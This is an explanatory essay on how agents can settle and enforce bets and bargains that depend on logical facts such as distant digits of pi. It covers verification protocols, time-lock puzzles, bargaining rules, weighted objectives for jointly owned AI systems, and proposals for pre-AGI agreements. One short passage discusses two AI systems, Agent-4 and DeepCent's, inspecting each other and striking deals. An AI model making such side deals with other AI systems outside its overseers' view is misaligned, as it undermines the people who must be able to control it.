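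Early interactive proofs required little work from the verifier but a lot from the prover. *Towards a Doubly Efficient IP = PSPACE* (Chen, Hong and colleagues, 2026) says that for a computation using S bits of memory, the prover could need a number of steps that grows like 2^(S log S). For just 1,000 bits, that number has about 3,000 digits. In later, "doubly efficient" protocols, the verifier does much less work than the original computation, and the prover's work is at most a fixed power of the original computation's. The newest protocol by Chen and colleagues works for any computation. Its verifier's time grows with a power of the memory and of 2^√(log T), where T is the number of steps in the computation. For 3 × 10^49 steps, 2^√(log T) is only about 7,000.

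These theorems work best for computations that need little memory, and the results of Yap and Allender and colleagues show that finding a digit of pi is one of them. An interactive proof could therefore convince Ben of a distant digit without his repeating the computation. But a protocol counts as doubly efficient even if the prover's work is the square or cube of the original. For the 10^43rd digit, the square of the original 3 × 10^49 operations is about 10^99, and the cube exceeds Lloyd's limit of 10^120, so using a general theorem of this kind could make a barely possible computation impossible.

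Ana can avoid the exchange of questions by producing a succinct proof, a short file that anybody can check. A succinct proof is secure only against provers with limited computing power, whereas the interactive proofs of Chen, Hong and their colleagues are secure even against provers with unlimited power. Blockchain systems already use succinct proofs widely. In 2022, Nehab and Teixeira estimated that making one costs several orders of magnitude more than the computation itself. If the factor were 1,000, a proof for the record pi computation would have needed about $517,000 of electricity, compared with $517 for the computation. Ana would pay this only if the stake were very large or many people needed to check the answer. Refereed delegation is usually cheaper when both agents can do the computation.

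All these methods show that a program ran correctly, not that it computes pi. If Ana and Ben agree on a faulty program, a perfect proof will certify its wrong answer. They should be particularly careful with Bailey and colleagues' method, because a long run of 0s or Fs can cause errors. Yap's algorithm avoids these errors for all positions beyond some point, but he notes that nobody knows where that point is. A safer contract would have the program calculate extra digits after the chosen one and report a failure if it found a long run of 0s or Fs.

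### Coins designed for slow computing and quick checking

Agents who only want a lottery can use, instead of pi, calculations that cryptographers have designed to take a long time to finish but be quick to check. In 1996, Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and David Wagner proposed time-lock puzzles, in which the solver starts with a number, squares it, keeps the remainder after division by a fixed number N, and repeats this a set number of times.

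Starting from 2, repeatedly squaring and keeping the remainder after division by N = 77 gives 4, 16, 25, 9 and so on. Each squaring needs the previous result, so a thousand computers can't finish much sooner than one. But anyone who knows that N is the product of the primes 7 and 11 can take a shortcut. One hundred squarings raise 2 to the power 2^100, but only the exponent's remainder after division by (7 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 60 matters. That remainder is 16, so the final result is the remainder of 2^16 after division by 77, which is 9, an odd number. In a real puzzle, N has hundreds of digits, and there is no known practical way to find its primes from N alone.

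The puzzle's maker knows the primes, so they can't fairly bet on the answer. But once somebody has solved the puzzle, the maker can publish the primes so that everyone can check the answer. It is hard to predict how long a puzzle will take to solve. In 1999, Rivest published a puzzle of about 80 trillion squarings that he expected to take 35 years. The programmer Bernard Fabrot solved it in 2019 after about three and a half years of computing.

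A verifiable delay function, an idea from 2018, removes the need for a trusted maker. It also takes many steps that must be done in sequence, but the solver ends up with a short proof as well as an answer. One version uses repeated squaring with an N whose factors nobody knows. Krzysztof Pietrzak's proof for it resembles Rothblum's example of halving. Ana gives the halfway result, which splits her claim into two claims of half the length. Ben uses a random number to combine them into a single claim of that same half length, instead of choosing one to check. If either was false, the combined claim is almost certainly false too, so he can keep halving. For 10^15 squarings, he reaches a claim he can check directly after about 50 rounds. A hash function can supply the random numbers, so Ana can write the entire proof without him.

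| Logical coin | Do more machines make it faster? | How others check the answer | Who could know it early? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distant hexadecimal digit of pi | Yes | By recomputing it or using a general method of proof | Whoever has the most computing power |
| Time-lock puzzle | Hardly | Quickly, once the maker reveals the primes | The maker |
| Verifiable delay function | Hardly | Quickly, using the attached proof | Nobody, if nobody knows the factors of N |

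A verifiable delay function would also solve the problem with flipping a coin by telephone, where Ana could refuse to reveal a losing choice. Ana and Ben each announce a number within the same minute, and a hash of the two numbers is the starting value for an hour of repeated squaring. Whoever announces last has no time to work out which number would win. Neither can then block the result, because anyone can finish the calculation. A thousand times more computers would help an agent little, although a faster processor would still get it the answer sooner. As with pi, nobody has proved that there is no shortcut, and a large quantum computer could find the factors of N.

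The two encryption companies can't switch to a question that is easier to settle. They need to know whether a fast way to factor large numbers exists, and a positive answer is easy to check. If somebody claims to have a fast method, the companies can give them a large number and multiply the factors they return. A negative answer would need a proof that no fast method exists, which may never be found. The companies could agree instead that one pays if somebody factors a listed number by 2040 and the other pays if nobody does. This insures them against the discovery of a fast method, which is what would harm their business, rather than against the mathematical fact that one exists.

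### Which deals remain unenforceable?

None of these methods helps if nobody can compute the answer. For the 10^(10^10)th digit of pi, neither side could supply the first fingerprint, because neither could compute as far as the halfway point. This is true even though the dispute would take only about 33 billion halvings, which a referee could get through given enough time. Proofs have the same limit, since a prover has to do the computation first. Unless somebody finds a much faster method, an escrow that depends on this digit will never open. The agents can enforce an immediate split, or a deadline after which the property is divided in fixed shares, but not any term that requires the digit.

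In other deals, the digit is easy to check but enforcement still fails. If the two agents in *A Problem About Bargaining and Logical Uncertainty* had signed a contract beforehand, an enforcer could make the paperclip maximizer hand over the universe that exists. But the staples maximizer would have to do its part only in a universe that doesn't exist. An escrow can't hold property from that universe, and nobody can observe whether the staples maximizer would have kept the deal.

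The comment about Agent-4 suggests that two AI systems that met could easily inspect each other and learn everything about each other's goals and precommitments. Agent-4 might then learn whether DeepCent's system would keep its promise, but it would have nothing to collect if the system broke it. To make the deal enforceable, DeepCent's system would have to deposit something it owns in this universe, which would make the offer a straight bet.

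## Is it better to agree now or after the facts are in?

Even when Ana and Ben can enforce a contract, they have to decide when to settle its terms. Wei Dai raised this question in *A Problem About Bargaining and Logical Uncertainty*, with an example meant to be more realistic than paperclips and staples. Two people are building an AI system together and negotiating over its goals. They don't know how capable it will be or how efficiently it will serve each of them, which Wei Dai counted as ignorance of logical facts. They could agree now on a weight for each person's goals and have the system maximise the weighted total. Or they could give it both sets of goals and a bargaining rule, and let it work out the weights when it knows more.

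Weights chosen now will probably look wrong once the facts are in. Suppose Ana and Ben weight their goals equally because they expect the system to serve both about equally well. If each unit of resources turns out to produce 3 units of value for Ana or 2 for Ben, the system will spend everything on Ana's goals. A bargaining rule applied at that point would give Ben a share. But waiting also has a disadvantage, and its size is easy to calculate if the unknown fact is a digit of pi.

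### The price of waiting

Suppose the system has one unit of a resource, which it can divide in any proportion. If a certain digit is odd, the whole unit is worth 4 to Ana or 1 to Ben. If the digit is even, the whole unit is worth 1 to Ana or 4 to Ben. Both think odd and even are equally likely, and neither gets anything unless they agree.

If they bargain after learning that the digit is odd, Nash's rule, which maximises the product of their gains, divides the unit in half, so Ana gets 2 and Ben gets 0.5. If the digit is even, Ana gets 0.5 and Ben gets 2. Before they know the digit, each therefore expects ½ × 2 + ½ × 0.5 = 1.25 from waiting.

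If they bargain before they know the digit, the same rule gives the whole unit to whoever can use it better. Ana gets 4 if the digit is odd and Ben gets 4 if it is even, so each expects 2. The gain comes from putting the resource where it produces the most. Sharing risk, which produced the gain in the warehouse example, adds nothing here because both value every unit equally. Once they know the digit, Ben has no reason to give up his half.

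Now suppose they agreed early and the digit is odd. Ana has 4 and Ben has nothing. If Ben could reopen the deal and have Nash's rule applied afresh, he would get 0.5 and Ana would fall from 4 to 2. If he loses nothing by reopening, the early deal has to give him at least 0.5 to prevent it. That takes half the unit, which removes the advantage of agreeing early. If he would lose 0.2 by reopening, he will settle for 0.3, or 30% of the unit. Ana then keeps 2.8, and each could expect 1.55 before the digit was known. The gain from agreeing early therefore depends on how hard it is to undo the deal. An AI system that needs nobody's consent once it is running would make that very hard, which is an argument for fixing the terms before launch.

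### Rules that give the same result early or late

In *Utilitarianism, Egalitarianism, and the Timing Effect in Social Choice Problems*, Myerson (1981) asked which rules for choosing among agreements avoid this dependence on timing. A rule is linear if an agreement made before the facts are known is worth as much to each person, on average, as the agreements the rule would have chosen afterwards. Myerson proved that any linear rule that never passes up an agreement that would be better for everyone must be utilitarian, meaning that it maximises a weighted sum of the people's utilities.

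A weaker condition, concavity, requires only that nobody expects to lose by agreeing early. Myerson combined it with independence of irrelevant alternatives, which requires that removing options the rule didn't choose doesn't change its choice. Only utilitarian and egalitarian rules then remain. Egalitarian rules give everyone equal gains and make those gains as large as possible.

| Rule | Ana and Ben if odd | Ana and Ben if even | Average for each if they wait | Average for each if they agree now |
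|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest product of gains (Nash) | 2 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 2 | 1.25 | 2 |
| Equal gains | 0.8 and 0.8 | 0.8 and 0.8 | 0.8 | 2 |
| Largest sum | 4 and 0 | 0 and 4 | 2 | 2 |

If Ana and Ben want to maximise the sum of their gains, it doesn't matter whether they agree before or after learning the digit. The expected sum is half the sum in the odd case plus half the sum in the even case, and their plan for one case doesn't affect the sum in the other. The best plan made in advance is therefore the one they would choose after learning the digit. The product of their expected gains can't be split by case in this way, because giving Ana more in the odd case changes how much a unit for Ben in the even case adds to the product.

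A fixed sum also has disadvantages. Ana and Ben must agree on how to compare a unit of her utility with one of his, which Nash's rule doesn't require. The sum also doesn't reflect whether each had a fair chance, as the economist Peter Diamond objected in 1967. The total is 100 whether Ana simply takes the painting they inherited or a digit decides who gets it, so a rule based only on the total doesn't favour the lottery. And if the digit is odd, Ben still gets nothing from the AI system, so he wants to reopen the deal.

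### A bargaining rule that never rewards delay

With Nash's rule, one side may lose by agreeing early. Suppose that if the digit is odd, Ana and Ben can divide 10 units in any way, while if it is even, their project gives Ana 8 units and Ben 2, and they can't transfer any. If they wait, they will divide the 10 units equally in the odd case, so Ana expects ½ × 5 + ½ × 8 = 6.5 and Ben expects 3.5. If they apply Nash's rule now, each expects 5, because Ana gets only 2 of the 10 units in the odd case. Agreeing now would lose Ana 1.5 units on average, so she will stall until somebody computes the digit.

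Perles and Maschler, in *The super-additive solution for the Nash bargaining game* (1981), designed a rule for two people who can put off an agreement while uncertainties resolve. People who follow it always prefer to agree at once. Each person starts from their favourite plan, and both make concessions until their plans meet. The size of a concession is the square root of the product of what one person gives up and what the other gains, and both must concede the same total amount.

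Ana's favourite plan for the AI system gives her the unit whatever the digit is. If she gives it up in the even case, she loses 0.5 on average and Ben gains 2, so the concession has size 1. Ben starts from his own favourite plan and gives up the unit in the odd case, also a concession of size 1. Their plans now match, and each expects 2. If they had waited, Ana would have given up half the unit in each case. Those concessions also have a total size of 1, but she would have lost 1.25 on average instead of 0.5. Agreeing early lets both people start with the concessions that lose them the least for their size, so neither can do worse than by waiting. In the example with 10 units, every concession loses the same amount for its size. The rule gives Ana 6.5 and Ben 3.5, which is what they would expect from waiting, so Ana has no reason to stall.

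*The Maschler-Perles solution* (Rosenmüller, 2011) describes this as the only rule with this property that also meets the usual requirements, such as not depending on the scale of each person's utility. Myerson's conclusion doesn't apply to it because it violates the independence condition. The rule works only for two people. *Non-existence of super-additive solutions for 3-person games* (Perles, 1982) proves that no rule for three people can satisfy the same axioms. *Extension of the Perles-Maschler Solution to N-Person Bargaining Games* (Calvo Ramón and Gutierrez, 1994) extends the method to larger groups, but any such extension must give up at least one axiom. The rule also removes only the motive for delay. If the digit turns out to be odd, Ben has the same reason to reopen the deal as under any other rule that leaves him with nothing.

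### Choosing the weights for a joint agent

In 1955, the economist John Harsanyi proved a theorem that seems to support fixed weights. Suppose a group and each of its members maximise expected utility, all using the same probabilities. If the group is indifferent between two options whenever every member is, the group's utility must be a weighted sum of the members' utilities. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) applies this to a machine that acts for two owners. If the owners have the same beliefs, a policy is Pareto optimal exactly when it maximises some fixed weighted sum of their expected utilities.

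The theorem doesn't specify the weights, but Ana and Ben can find suitable ones by first bargaining over expected payoffs. In their example, the best plan made in advance gives each an average of 2. The system will carry out that plan if it maximises a weighted sum of their utilities in which neither weight is more than four times the other. This partly answers Wei Dai's worry about choosing the wrong weights. If Ana and Ben can list the ways the system might turn out and give each a credence, they can choose weights that suit the whole list. But the weights are likely to be wrong if the system turns out in a way they never considered.

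Requiring shared probabilities is more restrictive than it looks. Mongin and Pivato (2018) report that Harsanyi's theorems extend poorly to Savage's framework, in which each person has their own probabilities. Economists treat that framework as standard, so Mongin and Pivato see this as a challenge to any use of the theorems.

Critch and Russell illustrate the problem with two people who own a robot that will divide a cake between them. Each values a whole cake at 30 and half a cake at 20. One is 90% sure that the cake will be red, and the other is 90% sure that it will be green. If the robot always splits the cake, each gets 20. If it gives the whole cake to whoever was right about the colour, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. No robot that maximises a fixed weighted sum of the owners' values can achieve this. It always splits the cake unless one owner's weight is at least twice the other's, in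 which case it favours that owner whatever the colour is.

Their theorem requires the weights to change. After each observation, the robot multiplies each owner's weight by the probability that owner had given to what the robot saw. If the weights start equal and the cake is red, they become 0.9 and 0.1, a ratio of 9 to 1. Giving the whole cake to the first owner then scores 9 × 30 = 270, while splitting it scores 9 × 20 + 1 × 20 = 200. The robot in effect settles a bet between its owners. If they had the same beliefs, both weights would shrink by the same factor and their ratio would stay fixed, as Harsanyi's theorem requires.

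Desai, Critch and Russell (2018), in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, tested this in a simulated grid with two goals. One owner wanted the agent to reach the first goal and believed that its moves always worked. The other wanted it to reach the second goal and believed that one move in five would go astray. In a world where moves always worked, the agent first headed towards the second goal. Each successful move cut the second owner's relative weight by a fifth. After eight moves, that weight was down to 17% of its starting value, and the agent turned towards the first goal. When they placed the agent in the unreliable world, its first move went astray. The first owner's weight fell to zero at once, because that owner had believed such a failure was impossible.

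They also estimated how much reward the losing owner could still expect at each step, based on that owner's own beliefs. The second owner's expectations stayed high until the agent turned, then fell sharply, while the first owner expected little after one move. Desai and colleagues warn that an owner in this position may be tempted to end the cooperation. Critch and Russell likewise expect such contracts to help negotiations only if the owners still uphold them after the bets are settled.

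### Do the weights shift for logical facts?

The result also holds for a single digit. In the proof, each owner averages their payoffs over what the machine might observe, using their own credences, and the calculation is the same even if one of those observations contradicts arithmetic. If Ana's credence in "odd" is 0.6 and Ben's is 0.4, and the system starts with equal weights, it should weight Ana's goals 3 to 2 relative to Ben's after finding that the digit is odd. If both have a credence of one half, as they probably should for a remote digit, the weights don't change.

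The case of many logical facts is harder. The theorem assumes each owner has a complete set of probabilities, fixed at the start, for everything the machine might ever observe. People who change their minds by thinking don't have such a set. Suppose Ana doubts a conjecture, spends a month on it and finds half a proof. If the machine later proves the conjecture, the theorem doesn't determine whether to judge her by her credence before that month or after it. In *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, an earlier version of the work, Critch (2017) suggests that logical inductors might help extend the theory to machines that others can copy or simulate, but gives no theorem about them.

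Shifting weights would also reward computing power. If Ben secretly computes the digit, finds that it is even and claims a credence of 0.99, while Ana honestly reports 0.5, the system will end up weighting his goals about twice as heavily as hers. Critch lists the temptation to misreport beliefs as an unsolved problem. He also assumes that the owners know each other's beliefs and have chosen not to revise their own, but Ana would be unwise not to revise hers if she suspected that Ben had done the calculation.

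### Deals that have to come early

*Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026), from the research group Forethought, considers deals that people could make before an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI systems would rapidly accelerate research. It describes agreements that benefit both sides only while they don't know how things will turn out. None of these agreements requires them to disagree about the odds.

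Some of these deals depend on a theoretical question. In one example, Ava's mathematical research depends on an unproved conjecture being true and Ben's depends on it being false, so they agree that whoever is proved right will pay the other. Another example concerns a moral theory that both think has a 10% chance of being correct. Ava believes that resources would do 100 times as much good if the theory is correct, while Ben values resources equally either way. Each will own 50 units whether or not it is correct. Ben agrees to give Ava his 50 units if the theory is correct, in exchange for 6 of hers if it is not. His expected holdings rise from 50 to 50.4, and her expected impact rises from 545 to about 1,040. An AI system that both trust could later judge the question, and the deal would lapse if the system reached no verdict.

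The largest deal Forethought discusses is between the United States and China. In its example, whichever country gains a decisive advantage in AI will control 10,000 units of resources and the other will be left with 1. Each country's utility is the logarithm of its resources, so going from 10 units to 100 is worth as much as going from 100 to 1,000. At even odds, each would accept a guaranteed 100 units in place of the gamble, which leaves a surplus of 9,800 units for them to divide. The surplus falls to 6,016 if one side has a 90% chance of winning and to 879 at 99%. This is the Hirshleifer effect again, but here the surplus shrinks gradually as information about the likely winner arrives.

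Forethought proves that the expected surplus can only shrink as both sides learn more, but one side may still prefer to wait. Suppose one country has an 80% chance of winning, and everyone expects news that will move this to either 70% or 90%. If the countries always split the surplus equally, a deal today gives the stronger one 5,789 units and the weaker one 4,211. Waiting is worth the same as a guaranteed 6,091 units to the stronger country and 3,759 to the weaker one, so the stronger country would rather wait. But those two amounts add up to only 9,850, so the weaker country can offer the stronger one 6,150 today and keep 3,850, which leaves both better off than waiting.

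Enforcement is the main difficulty, because no higher authority could force the winning country to hand over half of its resources. Forethought suggests that AI systems might be able to hold both countries to their promises, or that the countries could grow in step so that neither gained a decisive lead. A temporary agreement would be easier to accept. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959, for example, allowed for a review after 30 years. But if one side is stronger when the agreement expires, the new terms will reflect its strength, and both may race to be the stronger side by then.

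### What people might learn by waiting

The case for waiting is that people may not yet understand what they are trading. Forethought distinguishes this from simply losing a bet. Ben can't fault his reasoning if he agreed to a fair deal on a digit and lost, but he can if he gave up a claim on future resources because he couldn't imagine wanting them, and later saw how much good he could have done with them. In the 1990s, for example, the Russian government gave every citizen vouchers for a share of the national wealth. Most people sold theirs almost immediately for trivial sums, and a small number of insiders became extremely rich.

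A commenter on Wei Dai's post pointed out that someone whose own values conflict faces a similar choice between merging the values into a single weighted goal now and keeping them separate until they know more logical facts. Another commenter called keeping them separate the safe default, because it has little downside and discards nothing. With two people, though, waiting does have a downside, since Ana and Ben each lose 0.75 on average by leaving their terms open.

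Whether waiting is worth that loss depends on what they don't know. If they wait to learn a digit of pi, they find out only who will win and nothing about their goals, so they should sign early if the contract is enforceable. The joint AI system is a harder case, because they may have described their goals badly or misjudged what the system can do. Suppose an early agreement has probability m of resting on a mistake that makes it worthless to both, while later bargaining would still give each of them 1.25. Agreeing now is then worth 2(1 − m) to each, which is more than 1.25 only if m is below 37.5%. Ana and Ben might reasonably be unsure enough about how they would want to direct a very powerful system to put m above that.

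Forethought proposes several safeguards, including tests of whether people understand a deal before they enter it. A later judge could also cancel deals that were clearly unwise given what people knew at the time. But that judge would have to tell a mistake from bad luck, and everyone who had lost would have a reason to claim a mistake. A limit on how much people can commit is simpler. If Ana and Ben settle the use of a tenth of the resource now and bargain over the rest later, each expects 1.325 instead of 1.25. They get only a tenth of the gain from agreeing early, but they can lose no more than a tenth of the resource through a mistake. Forethought leans towards allowing a few kinds of early deal first. It most favours power-sharing between countries, although it considers those deals the hardest to bring about.
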